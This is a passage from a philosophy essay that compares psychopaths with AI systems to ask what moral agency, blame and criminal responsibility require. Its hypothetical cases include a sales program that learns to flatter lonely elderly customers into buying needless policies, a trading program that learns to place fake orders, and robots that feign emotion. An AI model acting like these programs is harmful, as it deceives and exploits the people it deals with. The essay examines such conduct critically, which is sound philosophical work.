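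Levy supports this by comparing the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows a community's rules but does not think they bind her. He then imagines a psychopath in a slaveholding society who doesn't help catch runaways, although his neighbours believe everyone has a moral duty to help. Levy thinks we should not condemn him for this, because he neither followed nor ignored any genuine moral reason. To the psychopath, Levy says, breaking a genuine moral rule is no different, because he is still breaking a rule that other people care about and he does not.

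But the two cases differ even from the psychopath's point of view. He harms nobody by staying at home while his neighbours hunt for the runaway, but he knows that robbing the woman makes her poor. Levy compares the psychopath's attitudes towards two rules, whereas the woman resents his attitude towards her.

Levy also argues that psychopaths have trouble with *mental time travel*, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. He thinks that being a person involves having plans that extend over time, and that harming a person is especially bad because it interferes with these plans. Someone who cannot mentally travel in time may not understand why plans matter to people, so he can intend to distress a victim, as he might an animal, but not to ruin her plans for her life. Levy cites a psychopath who said he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug.

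The IEET essay objects that the evidence for this deficit is thin, and that even if we accept the argument, we could still blame a psychopath for causing the kinds of suffering he does understand. Levy himself says that the deficit may be limited to lower-functioning psychopaths. A man who could keep up a confidence trick for months would probably not have it. Levy concludes only that many psychopaths deserve less blame than other offenders, and that a few may deserve none.

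### Blame as a response to a judgement

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert connect blame to what an action expresses. When the swindler takes the woman's savings, he shows that he doesn't count her ruin as a reason against taking them. Talbert argues in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021) that such a judgement can be enough to make resentment appropriate. The swindler can make this judgement without understanding the word "wrong", as long as he can weigh reasons. Talbert, like most philosophers in this debate, stipulates that the psychopath can do this well.

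An agent is not blameworthy just because it can make some judgements about reasons. Gary Watson imagines a creature called Psychlops, which can judge that something's flavour is a reason to eat it, and little else. If Psychlops eats a man, it acts as though his death did not matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert agrees with Watson that human psychopaths are different. They weigh many kinds of reason, live among other people as relatives and colleagues, and can oppose someone's interests precisely because those interests are hers. The swindler, for example, knows a good deal about the women he robs and uses that knowledge against them.

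Talbert is replying to Dana Nelkin, who thinks this sophistication makes no difference. In her view, the psychopath fails to respect people but does not *disrespect* them, because he cannot see their interests as giving him reasons. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. He makes them happy, but not for their sake, so he is not kind. By the same reasoning, she argues, a psychopath who enjoys hurting people is not cruel.

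Talbert replies that something close to gratitude would still be appropriate towards the pleasant psychopath. If a stranger does us a favour, we don't take back our thanks on learning that he enjoyed doing it. This is true, but a simpler reply is that kindness and cruelty may not be symmetrical. To be kind, one has to care about somebody. But a boy who pulls the legs off a frog because he likes to watch it struggle is cruel even if he has no view about the frog's moral standing.

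Talbert's best argument concerns the capacity for moral understanding, which Nelkin requires for blame. Suppose a second swindler has this capacity and robs an old woman in the same way, but never considers whether he is doing wrong. Like the psychopath, he knows that she will be ruined and doesn't count that against his plan. Nelkin thinks blameworthy indifference involves being aware of moral facts and not caring, but the second swindler wasn't aware of them either. If blame requires actual awareness, then he isn't blameworthy, and neither are many ordinary wrongdoers. If the capacity for awareness is enough, Nelkin has to explain how a capacity the swindler didn't use makes his attitude towards the woman any worse than the psychopath's.

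This is a serious problem for Nelkin but a smaller one for Wallace, who thinks the capacity matters because it makes our demand on the wrongdoer fair, not because it makes his attitude worse. If two lifeguards fail to notice a drowning swimmer, one because he is looking at his phone and the other because he has suddenly gone blind, the swimmer's family can fairly blame only the first, because only he could have seen the swimmer. The psychopathic swindler resembles the blind lifeguard if he really could not see why the woman's ruin mattered, but unlike the lifeguard, he knew what was happening to her and that he was causing it.

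The dispute therefore depends partly on what resentment involves. Talbert suggests that an emotion is fitting if the thought it contains is accurate. The woman's resentment then fits the psychopath if it contains only the thought "you deliberately treated me in a way I did not deserve", but not if it also contains the thought "and you could have understood that". Talbert thinks resentment plausibly contains only the first thought, and that even if it also contains the second, the woman could feel a very similar emotion that doesn't.

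Ramirez thinks it would be unfair to resent a psychopath but fair to hate him or hold him in contempt, because these attitudes respond to his judgement that other people don't matter. He compares the psychopath to an atheist who works on her community's holy day. He says her neighbours could not fairly condemn her in religious terms, but that contempt might be appropriate. The example doesn't support his view, because if no god has commanded a day of rest, she has made no mistake and doesn't deserve their contempt. The swindler deserves contempt because the women he robbed really do matter. Ramirez's non-moral blame therefore depends on a moral truth, though it doesn't require the psychopath to be able to grasp that truth.

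Talbert is right that the woman need not withdraw her judgement of the swindler on learning that he is a psychopath. He knew what he was doing to her and did not care. But if he cannot understand why it mattered, she has no reason to expect a meaningful apology, and Wallace is right that it would be unfair to demand one. The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things people do when they blame each other.

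### Three kinds of responsibility

Watson distinguishes *attributability* from *accountability*. An act is attributable to an agent if it reflects the agent's own ends and commitments. The agent is accountable for it if it is fair to make demands on him and to respond with resentment or sanctions. An infant who knocks a book onto your foot is responsible in neither sense. Watson thinks psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them but that they are not accountable for it. Talbert thinks they are responsible in both senses, and Nelkin thinks they are responsible in neither.

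David Shoemaker adds a third kind, *answerability*, which concerns the agent's judgement. A person is answerable if he can give his reasons for doing one thing rather than another, and could in principle have weighed them differently. For Shoemaker, each kind of responsibility concerns a different quality of the agent. The table applies all three kinds to the swindler.

| Kind of responsibility | What we assess | The swindler |
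|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The agent's character | Responsible, because the fraud expresses what he cares about |
| Answerability | The agent's judgement | Partly responsible, because he can explain why he chose fraud over honest work but may be unable to weigh moral reasons |
| Accountability | The agent's regard for other people | Not responsible, because he cannot treat the women's feelings as reasons |

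Shoemaker argues that we can think badly of a psychopathic swindler's character and ask him why he did it, but that anger demanding more regard for his victims is out of place if he is incapable of that regard.

Shoemaker thinks psychopaths are not accountable because their emotional deficit makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay considers this argument ambiguous. Psychopaths might understand other people's emotions but not share them, or they might not understand them either. Similarly, they might be aware of moral reasons but unmoved by them, or unaware of them altogether.

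Shoemaker says that psychopaths only fail to share other people's emotions. Finlay argues that this leaves him with a dilemma:

- **Suppose that psychopaths are unaware of moral reasons.** That would plausibly excuse them, but it doesn't follow from a failure to share emotions. If the swindler understands how desperate the woman will be, he can know that her desperation is the reason other people would give for not robbing her.
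- **Suppose that psychopaths are aware of moral reasons but unmoved by them.** This does follow from a failure to share emotions, but it is a poor excuse, because people could then escape blame merely by being left cold. It also conflicts with evidence that psychopaths often cannot say why an act is wrong.

One possible response is that being moved by a reason is part of recognising it. The swindler would then fail to recognise the reason because he doesn't care, even if he knew all the relevant facts. Finlay replies that this would explain psychopaths' unusual answers in experiments only if they were reporting their own views about what matters. But most of their answers are close to everyone else's, and they don't live by them, so they seem to be reporting what other people think. If they understood other people's emotions, they should be able to report those views accurately.

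Finlay concludes that psychopaths have trouble understanding emotions as well as sharing them. On this view, they are not to blame when they fail to see what they are doing to someone, but they are when they know the relevant facts and don't care. Shoemaker told him in correspondence that he similarly accepts that psychopaths know about emotions the way a person born blind knows that grass is green. Finlay thinks this is a failure of understanding, not merely a failure to share feelings.

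Finlay's charge that Shoemaker's argument conflicts with the evidence relies on Blair's small study, and later results have somewhat weakened the charge. The other charge remains, because Shoemaker still has to show that someone who knows about a moral reason but is unmoved by it should not be blamed. Wallace and Talbert would disagree about that too, unless being unmoved is a sign that the person could not have understood the reason.

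Sinnott-Armstrong uses experiments to argue that psychopaths lack this understanding. In tests of responses that take less than a second, prisoners low in psychopathy reacted negatively to words for moral wrongs, such as "murder". Prisoners high in psychopathy reacted much less or not at all, though they reacted normally to other unpleasant things. He infers that they do not appreciate wrongness, and so are not accountable, although their acts are attributable to them. The result is interesting because such fast reactions are hard to fake. But a pathologist who reads about murder every day might also stop reacting to the word, and we wouldn't conclude that she no longer appreciates what is wrong with murder.

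### Responsibility in one sense but not another

If there are several kinds of responsibility, a machine could have one without the others. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard draws on Watson and Shoemaker to argue that we might hold AI systems responsible in some of the senses in which we hold people responsible, even if not in all of them. His approach leaves room for machines that are neither full moral agents nor mere tools.

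The approach can be tried on a hypothetical counterpart of the swindler. A company trains a program to sell insurance by telephone. Nobody tells it to look for lonely people, but in training it learns to chat affectionately with elderly customers who live alone, because they then buy expensive policies they don't need.

**Attributability.** The program would treat the next lonely customer the same way, so in one sense the tendency is part of its character. But attributability requires more than a stable tendency, since a roof can have a stable tendency to leak without being responsible for leaking. Watson requires ends and commitments, and a program that can only pursue sales looks more like Psychlops than like a human psychopath. A program that weighed many different aims against each other would be a better candidate for attributability.

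To be **answerable** in Shoemaker's sense, the program would have to give the considerations that actually led to its choice, and be able to choose differently after weighing them again. A program might do this without having any feelings, but making up plausible reasons afterwards, however fluently, would not be enough. Engineers may be able to find out which features of a call set off the affectionate talk, but their explanation would not be the program's own answer.

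**Accountability** is the hardest kind of responsibility for a machine to have. A customer who resents the program wants it to have had some regard for her. If the program can't have any, it is in the same position as the psychopath on Shoemaker's theory, and Wallace would say that it can't understand her demand. Talbert holds that a psychopath is blameworthy even without moral understanding, so a machine's lack of it would not rule out blame either. The machine would still have to make judgements about reasons, and be much more like a human being than Psychlops is.

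Wallace argues that we should not blame people who cannot grasp moral reasons, because doing so would be unfair to them. This argument does not cover a program that feels nothing and has no interests, because such a program is not a moral patient and we cannot treat it unfairly. Blaming the program might still be pointless, and it might be unfair to the customer if it let the company avoid paying her back. Anyone who wants to exempt such a program from blame on Strawsonian grounds therefore has to argue that resentment does not fit it, not that resentment would be unfair.

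### Asking about practices instead of conditions

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) suggest in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* that philosophers should ask how, and how far, machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility. They think philosophers should ask this instead of asking which conditions make something a moral agent and whether machines could meet them. The new question is ethical and political, and they think we can discuss it without using the term "moral agent".

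One of Behdadi and Munthe's reasons is that people in the debate mean different things by their key terms. Some would hold machines responsible because doing so is socially useful, whether or not the machines are moral agents. Another reason is that the theoretical dispute may make little practical difference. They cite Linda Johansson's proposal that if a machine shows the outward signs we rely on in people, we should treat it *as if* it had the mental states that moral agency requires. Both functionalists and people who think moral agency requires consciousness could accept this.

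Their approach would consider factors including the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do, and the effects on how people treat each other. They mention Sven Nyholm's proposal that people and machines might share responsibility for work they do together. They also suggest that our attitude to a very advanced learning machine might change gradually, as it does towards a growing child.

They especially hope to make progress on what Andreas Matthias called the *responsibility gap*. If a learning machine does harm that its makers could not have predicted, it seems unfair to blame them, but the machine may not be blameworthy either. Some philosophers would divide responsibility among the designers, users and investors. Behdadi and Munthe point out that any such proposal raises further ethical questions about how much each should bear.

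We probably cannot decide how far to include machines, though, without the conditions that Behdadi and Munthe want to set aside. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program cancels an urgent operation. The patient's family might ask for an explanation, demand an apology or call for a penalty. An explanation from the program is useless unless it matches what led to the cancellation, and a penalty is useless unless it changes what the program does. The family may not value an apology unless whoever apologizes understands what was wrong with cancelling the operation. These requirements are very close to answerability, reasons-responsiveness and moral understanding.

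Behdadi and Munthe partly accept this. They say that the features that both sides of the old debate discussed can still be used, but to decide what we ought to require of humans and machines that take part in a practice. This is an improvement, because different practices can have different requirements. The hospital can decide whether to rely on the program's explanations without first finding out whether the program is conscious, and it can refuse to let the program apologise on the hospital's behalf without settling what a moral agent is.

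The case of psychopaths shows why usefulness alone cannot answer the new question. If blaming psychopaths made them behave better, we would have a reason to include them in the practice of blame, but Wallace would still object that this was unfair to anyone who could not understand the demand. Behdadi and Munthe raise a similar difficulty. They ask whether, if social benefits can justify holding a machine responsible, we should also hold infants or people with severe intellectual disabilities responsible when that would be beneficial. Anyone who says no has to explain what infants lack, which brings back the question about conditions.

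They also argue that if we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, we should err on the side of treating it as one. But wrongly treating something as a moral agent can also harm people. If the insurance company persuaded a court that its sales program was the responsible party, elderly customers might never get their money back.

Behdadi and Munthe call their main worry the *demarcation problem*. Any requirement that keeps machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the requirement to include all of them may let machines in. They are unsure how serious this problem is. It arises for the swindler and the sales program, because a requirement of remorse would probably exclude both, while a requirement of being able to state plausible reasons might admit both. Someone who wants to blame the swindler but not the program has to name a difference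 between them, such as consciousness or the range of reasons each can weigh, and explain why that difference should matter to the people they harmed.

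## What follows for machines if psychopaths are moral agents

Suppose a psychopathic trader places large orders for a share, waits for other people to bid up the price, then cancels his orders and sells. He knows that the buyers will lose money, and he feels nothing about it. A rival bank uses a program whose only goal is to make as much profit as possible. Its instructions don't mention fake orders, but it finds that they are profitable and starts to place them. Nerantzi gives market manipulation as an example of what a machine with only that goal might do. Most people would blame the trader but not the program. If their reason is that the program has no conscience, they have to explain why this doesn't excuse the trader too.

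### The argument and its reverse

The argument from psychopaths to machines runs as follows:

1. Psychopaths lack moral emotions.
2. Psychopaths are moral agents.
3. So a being can be a moral agent without moral emotions.
4. So a machine's lack of moral emotions does not, by itself, exclude it from moral agency.

The reverse argument starts with machines:

1. Machines are not moral agents, because they lack moral emotions and moral agency requires them.
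2. Psychopaths lack moral emotions too.
3. So psychopaths are not moral agents.

Both arguments are valid, but they cannot both have true premises, because one assumes that psychopaths are moral agents and the other concludes that they are not. Someone who is sure that the trader did wrong will use his case to argue that moral agency does not require guilt, while anyone convinced that wrongdoing requires a conscience will excuse both the trader and the program. A third option is to deny that psychopaths lack moral emotions, in which case both arguments fail.

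Neither argument shows that any machine is a moral agent. A thermostat also lacks moral emotions, and the case of the trader gives us no reason to call it a moral agent. Dropping moral emotions as a requirement would remove one obstacle for the trading program, but to be a moral agent it would still have to act for moral reasons and be answerable for what it does.

The reverse argument affects only people who exclude machines for lacking moral emotions. Himma excludes them because they are not conscious, so he can blame the trader without contradicting himself. Even someone who relies on moral emotions but cannot bring herself to excuse the trader doesn't have to accept the program as a moral agent, though she does need a better reason to exclude it.

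### Where the comparison may break

The trader may not lack moral emotions altogether. Most psychopaths seem to have weak ones, and if he feels even slight guilt, his case shows only that slight guilt is enough. In the same way, a woman with poor eyesight who drives safely proves that drivers don't need perfect sight, but not that they could manage with none. Moral agency could require a minimum of guilt, above which more makes no difference. So the fact that few people would call a man with half the usual guilt half a moral agent suggests, but doesn't show, that agency doesn't depend on guilt. The argument works only if there is a moral agent with no moral emotions at all, and researchers have not established that there is one.

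The trader is also sentient. He enjoys winning, hates losing and feels physical pain. Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. The trader has that, so he is not a counterexample to her main claim, even if he has never felt guilty. Nerantzi cites a 2016 study in which Brislin and others found that psychopaths tolerate more pain than other people and linked this to their indifference to the pain of others. This tolerance may put psychopaths slightly closer to machines, but they still know what pain is like.

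The program also doesn't have interests in the way the trader does. His bonus is good for him, and prison would be bad for him. If the bank changed the program's goal to losing money, the program would be no worse off. Having something to lose matters a great deal for punishment, but it is less clear that it matters for moral agency. Although some good acts are sacrifices, a woman who gives a stranger directions acts well while sacrificing almost nothing. Semler suggests that an agent without consciousness might have more desires for other people's good than for its own, since it would get no pleasure from looking after itself.

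A related difference weakens the case for the program's moral agency even more. As Nerantzi notes, an AI agent can pursue a goal without being able to choose or reconsider it. The trader could decide that he has enough money and do something else with his life. Even if the program had feelings, it could only look for more profit, so the buyers' losses could never count against a trade unless they affected profit.

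Finally, the trader grew up among people who taught him morality. His parents told him off for hitting, and he learned the word "unfair" by arguing about whose turn it was. These lessons may not have moved him, but they gave him moral concepts, and people have warned him and complained to him in those terms for decades. The trading program has no such history. If the history matters because it supplied concepts, a machine might acquire them in another way, for instance from human writing. If it matters because it made the trader a member of a community that can fairly expect things of him, a machine would need to join the community too. Some philosophers doubt that an upbringing makes even a human psychopath a member of that community. On the view Nerantzi traces to Antony Duff and Paul Litton, he is an outsider who never saw why other people's values mattered, rather than a rebel who understands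 them and rejects them.

### Bad moral agents

Elisa Aaltola takes psychopaths' failings as evidence that a moral agent needs affective empathy. Semler replies that there are other explanations. Psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but choose not to act on them or lack the motivation to do so. If so, they "might just be bad moral agents". Or they may not be moral agents, but for a reason other than their lack of affective empathy. Following Litton, Semler points out that they have many deficits in rational self-governance, which might make them less responsive to reasons.

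Either explanation blocks Aaltola's inference, but only one supports the argument from psychopaths to machines. If psychopaths are bad moral agents, then a moral agent can lack affective empathy. But if poor self-governance prevents them from being moral agents, they show nothing about what an unfeeling but well-organised being could do. This doesn't undermine Semler's case for machines, which rests on an analysis of what moral agents must be able to do, not on psychopaths. She acknowledges that no known being has cognitive empathy but entirely lacks affective empathy.

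The trader seems to govern himself well, since his scheme takes patience and planning. The remaining suggestion is that he is a bad moral agent, which could mean either that he is a moral agent who does badly or that he isn't one at all. A man who loses every game of chess is still playing chess, whereas a toddler who pushes the pieces around is not. The trader is like the man only if moral considerations can make some difference to what he does. Hiding his fake orders doesn't show that they can, because he would hide them just to avoid a fine. Better evidence would be that he sometimes spared a victim when he had nothing to gain by it, or that he dropped a complaint of his own after somebody convinced him it was unfair.

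The trading program is more like the toddler. It has no way to weigh the buyers' interests, so it neither misjudges them nor gives them too little weight. Semler says that cash machines and simple chatbots aren't moral agents on her account, and the trading program belongs with them, even though it is more sophisticated.

### Coeckelbergh's psychopathic robots

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that robots that only follow rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), he adds that unemotional military robots would lack true moral capacity and so pose a great moral threat.

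Calling a robot that only follows rules "psychopathic" is odd in one way, because psychopaths are notorious for breaking rules. Such a robot is dangerous because its rules will sometimes fit the situation badly. Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* quotes an example by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello. Soldiers break into a house in a Sikh village, and two small boys run towards them after a ball, each wearing the ceremonial dagger called a kirpan, while their mother chases them and screams. The soldiers will probably see children at play and a frightened mother, but a robot might register two armed figures closing in fast and a third making threatening noises. Coeckelbergh argues that emotion helps people see what matters in a case like this, and a robot with only rules would lack that help.

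Coeckelbergh thinks engineers might build robots that learn to *appear* to have emotions, and that this could be enough for robots to take part in moral life even without real feelings, because human morality relies on appearances too. Coeckelbergh (2009) develops the idea in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*. A woman who finds her neighbour's car across her drive blames him without checking that he is conscious. A court can't look into a defendant's mind either, so it has to imagine how the crime happened, and Coeckelbergh thinks some ways of imagining it are better than others. He calls the agency and responsibility that we ascribe on the basis of appearances *virtual*. Drivers slow down for a speed bump without experiencing it as an agent, but they might well experience a humanoid robot as one.

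Coeckelbergh's proposal is more modest than Floridi and Sanders's, because he leaves open what robots really are. He also says that virtual responsibility should lead at most to virtual blame and punishment.

Psychopaths are a problem for this view because many are good at faking emotion. Suppose a swindler weeps in court and says he is sorry, and the judge shortens his sentence. A week later, a guard finds a letter in which the swindler boasts about his performance. Coeckelbergh could say that the letter is another appearance, and a more reliable one. But it is more reliable only because it is better evidence of whether the man was sorry. Coeckelbergh is right that we have to judge remorse by appearances, but it doesn't follow that the appearance of remorse can replace actual remorse.

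It is also unclear why apparent emotion would make a robot safer. If a robot is dangerous because it doesn't care about people, a sympathetic face only makes the danger harder to notice. Nerantzi suspects that people fear psychopaths and AI systems partly because both can fake emotion. Coeckelbergh has a better version of his idea, in which robots would learn which emotional responses suit which situations. A nursing robot that stopped pulling whenever a patient winced would be safer than one that followed a fixed procedure, but it would be just as safe with a blank face.

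The best-known objection to robots with apparent emotions is that they deceive people. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that people who feel loved or cared for by a robot do so because they believe it has properties it lacks. Coeckelbergh separates three charges: that such robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be something they are not. He answers the first by saying that robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually just want people to find them easy to communicate with. He adds that even deliberate deception can be innocent, since no one objects to children's films about talking bears. On the second charge, he asks why it should matter that the emotions are artificial if people enjoy the conversation, given that audiences happily respond to characters in films and games.

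The comparison with films is weak, at least for adults, because they know they are watching a film. If an old man turns down a weekend with his daughter because he falsely believes his robot would miss him, he loses something he cares about. Coeckelbergh accepts part of this. He agrees with the Sparrows that it would be wrong to use robots to reduce old people's contact with other people, and he advises designers who want people to trust their robots not to build ones that lead people to complain of deception.

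### Novelli's argument from behaviour to feeling

Coeckelbergh thinks behaviour may be the only evidence we have. Novelli thinks we can learn what a machine feels from its behaviour, and he uses psychopaths to explain how. He wants to know whether a machine is a moral patient, not whether it is a moral agent. Suppose a power surge in a hospital will either kill a terminally ill patient or destroy several AI doctors. Someone has to decide which to save, and cannot wait for philosophers to prove whether the AI doctors feel anything.

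Novelli proposes looking for tasks that people do badly when they lack a particular feeling. If a machine does such a task reliably well, that is some evidence that it has the feeling. His main example is moral talk. He quotes cases from Hare, including a man who said he wanted to make life easier for his hard-working mother but planned to spend the money he had stolen from her on a party. Another inmate said that the person he had murdered had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". Novelli thinks these men misuse moral language because they don't associate the words with the right feelings. A machine that used such language competently might therefore have the feelings they lack.

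A standard objection is that a machine could behave perfectly without feeling anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a program that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table covering every possible sentence. Novelli answers that no such program could exist. He cites Stuart Shieber's calculation that the largest table the universe could store would guarantee sensible replies for only about 37 seconds.

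He makes a similar reply to John Searle, who imagined a brain made of water pipes. Novelli calculates that with ordinary pipes this brain would be about the size of Great Britain, and that its water would have to move at more than 600 times the speed of light to keep up with a real brain. The speed he gives is wrong, because by his own figures the water would have to move 2,000,000 times as fast as a nerve impulse travelling at 100 metres per second, which is 200,000 kilometres per second, or about two-thirds of the speed of light. Water in a pipe can't move that fast either, so his conclusion still holds. But he has shown only that two imaginary machines are impossible, and an unfeeling machine that talks sensibly about morality might work in some other way.

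Another problem with Novelli's use of psychopaths is that experiments provide much less evidence of their moral incompetence than Hare's anecdotes do. Novelli says that "successful" psychopaths function better because their amygdalas work normally, giving them the fear and other emotions that criminal psychopaths lack. But the psychopaths outside prison whom Andrea Glenn and others studied gave ordinary answers to moral questions despite having less active amygdalas. If they can give ordinary answers with abnormal feelings, ordinary answers are not good evidence of normal feelings, even in people.

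The more basic problem is that a task may require a feeling in people but not in machines. A colour-blind man may be bad at picking out ripe tomatoes, but a sorting machine does it well by measuring light, and no one infers that the machine experiences red. Novelli's best reply is an argument from Karl Popper and John Eccles that evolution would not have produced and kept feelings if unfeeling brains could do the same work just as efficiently. This is some reason to think that feelings are useful in animals, which evolved under particular constraints. It is much weaker evidence about machines, because engineers have different materials and methods.

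Novelli's evidence about machines is also out of date. He reprints a 2015 conversation in which someone asked a Google chatbot what was immoral and it replied, "the fact that you have a child". Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, so anyone who accepts his test must take seriously the possibility that they have feelings.

If Novelli is right, robots would lose much of their appeal for dangerous work. The military wants robots partly so that human soldiers don't have to risk their lives, but a robot that made good moral decisions would probably be a moral patient, so people could not treat it as expendable. His argument also conflicts with the argument from psychopaths to machines. His requires that psychopaths be bad at moral reasoning because they feel too little, while the other works best if they reason well enough to be moral agents despite feeling too little.

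### Four cases compared

The table applies seven accounts of moral agency to a typical adult, a psychopath like the trader, an ordinary thermostat and the trading program.

| Account and its main requirement | Typical adult | Psychopath | Thermostat | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himma: free choice, knowledge of right and wrong, consciousness | Yes | Probably, because he is conscious, makes choices and knows which acts are wrong; no, if this knowledge takes moral emotion | No | No, because it is not conscious |
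| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability, and the power to cause good or evil | Yes | Yes | No, because it cannot change its own rules | Yes for an observer who cannot see the code; perhaps not for an engineer who can, since its method of learning stays the same |
| Sullins: independence, apparent intentions, apparent sense of responsibility | Yes | Yes, if colleagues can make sense of his conduct only by assuming that he recognises duties | No | No, because the goal of profit explains everything it does |
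| Véliz: sentience and responsiveness to moral reasons | Yes | Doubtful, because he can feel pain but may not care about anyone else's | No | No, because it feels nothing |
| Aaltola: affective empathy | Yes | No, if he lacks it; possibly, if he has it but seldom uses it | No | No, because it shares nobody's feelings |
| Semler: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, moral understanding | Yes | Perhaps a bad one; if he is not one, poor self-governance may be the reason | No | No, because it weighs nothing except profit |
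| Coeckelbergh: the appearance of moral agency, which makes something a virtual agent | Yes | Yes, as long as he seems to others to be one | No, because people don't experience it as an agent | Probably not, though a human face and voice might change that |

Most of the disagreement is about the psychopath. The program fails on nearly every account, but only Aaltola's excludes it because it lacks an emotional response to other people. If the trader convinced everyone that Aaltola was wrong to require this response, the program's result would be the same on the other six accounts. The argument from psychopaths would matter more for a better machine, such as Semler's imaginary robot, which has moral concepts and can weigh other people's interests.

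### Criminal responsibility

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree, and in a case like the trading program's, they may have nobody to convict. In *Crimes without criminals*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) call harmful activity by an AI system "hard AI crime" when no human planned it or could even have foreseen it. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm, and nobody at the bank has one if nobody there intended or foresaw the fake orders.

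In her paper on the analogy with psychopaths, Nerantzi asks who can be criminally responsible at all. Young children are exempt even when they mean to do harm, and she compares two positions on whether people who lack moral emotion should be exempt too.

The *Denial Thesis* holds that psychopaths are not morally responsible, because they cannot respond to moral reasons, and that the criminal law should not convict people who are not morally responsible. The insanity defence, which now covers people who don't know what they are doing, would then have to cover some emotional impairments too. The *Acceptance Thesis* holds that psychopaths are criminally responsible, either because they can reason about what to do or because the law doesn't require moral responsibility. Courts generally side with acceptance when the defendant is a psychopath, while legal scholars mostly side with denial when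 they discuss AI.

Nerantzi argues that if lacking moral emotions is enough to excuse AI systems from criminal responsibility, it should excuse psychopaths too. Anyone who thinks it right to convict psychopaths therefore needs another reason to rule out convicting a machine. She doesn't claim that machines should stand trial, since they differ from psychopaths in other ways, such as not being conscious.

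The machine case also raises the question of whether punishment requires the capacity to suffer, which lawyers had little reason to discuss. Until recently, Nerantzi says, nearly everyone who might face punishment could suffer. A common argument against punishing machines is that they can't suffer. Companies can't either, and some legal systems convict them, but a fine on a company at least costs its owners money.

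Nerantzi also links each thesis to a general view of the law. In this account, people who consistently deny responsibility care about what goes on inside the agent and want convictions to be accurate about blame, while people who consistently accept it care about outward behaviour and want the law to help society cooperate. This division is too simple, because Scanlon's followers accept that psychopaths are responsible on the basis of an inner capacity, the ability to weigh reasons. Someone who agrees with Scanlon could consistently convict the trader and acquit the program, because the program weighs only one thing.

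*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor 2019) makes the most detailed argument from psychopaths to the liability of machines. It compares two medical robots that each give a patient a fatal drug. One doesn't know the patient is allergic to it, while the other knows and gives him the drug to kill him and save the cost of his treatment. Lagioia and Sartor think the law may need to treat the second case differently, as it would if the robots were doctors.

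They identify three capacities that might matter for criminal responsibility: awareness of what one is doing and what will result, knowledge of which rules apply and how a penalty would affect one's interests, and a moral motive to comply. They think AI systems can have the first two but doubt that any has the third.

Lagioia and Sartor then turn to the "partial psychopath", Duff's term for someone who can't understand morality but can look after his own interests. The law generally holds such a person responsible, so it evidently doesn't require a moral motive, and they conclude that it need not require one of machines either. Some scholars object to convicting psychopaths. Stephen Morse, for example, would detain them under civil law instead. One of the main objections is that punishing a person for something he cannot understand is wrong violates his fundamental rights. Lagioia and Sartor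 reply that this objection doesn't protect machines unless machines have such rights.

They argue that a capacity to respond to reasons is necessary but not sufficient for criminal responsibility, and that no court can convict a machine unless legislators first make that possible. They think legislators should decide based on whether convicting machines would deter crime.

The argument from psychopathy works against the claim that the law can't convict a machine because it has no moral motive. It gives weaker support to the claim that machines resemble the defendants the law already convicts. Courts don't ask whether a psychopath is conscious or has a life that prison would spoil, because they assume both, so their not asking doesn't show that they would convict a defendant who lacked them.

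Many machines also fall well short of a partial psychopath. Lagioia and Sartor discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that two artists set up in 2014 to spend up to $100 a week in bitcoin on random items from an illegal online market. Its purchases included a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a set of master keys and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the program along with the pills, but later dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions raised by the exhibition of the purchases. The program had no information about whether the pills were legal, and the threat of a penalty would not have changed what it bought.

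A machine that took penalties into account would be like the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when disobeying would leave him worse off. Lagioia and Sartor see this as a risk of building machines that can decide for themselves when to break a rule. That ability has good uses, such as letting a driverless car cross a solid line to avoid pedestrians, but a machine could also use it to break any law that got in the way of its goal.

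Deterrence works on the trader because he doesn't want to go to prison. The trading program would avoid fines only if they reduced the profit it was designed to make, and that profit belongs to the bank. Fining the bank would change the program's calculations just as much as fining the program, and would also give the bank a reason to check what its program had learned.

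## How far language models resemble the psychopath

Nerantzi's comparison with psychopaths concerns agents like the trading program, which pursue a given goal and cannot reconsider it. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, describes a related danger. If engineers told a machine to satisfy people's preferences, except those that make others suffer, and defined suffering by signs such as screaming and weeping, Arvan thinks the machine would stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to her room. He calls such machines "inhuman" artificial moral agents, but his use of the term leaves open whether they really are moral agents.

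Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't fit this description well. They learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, including novels, court judgments and advice columns. Developers then train them further to behave in desired ways. In the method Lu describes, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its predictions to adjust the first. The resulting chatbot can explain why parents may send a screaming child to her room. Nobody has given it a single quantity, such as profit, to maximise in every conversation.

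Language models still resemble psychopaths in two ways. Both can talk fluently about morality, but this talk may not come from any concern for other people. There is also doubt about what each feels, and in a language model's case, about whether it feels anything at all.

### Moral rules and other rules

Blair asked offenders whether an act such as hitting would be permissible if the teacher allowed it. A chatbot would very likely say no, but that would prove little, because the chatbot may have learned the answer from published discussions of the experiment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) raises the same worry about earlier experiments in which models and people closely agreed on when somebody had broken a rule. Those experiments' test cases were already on the internet when developers trained the models.

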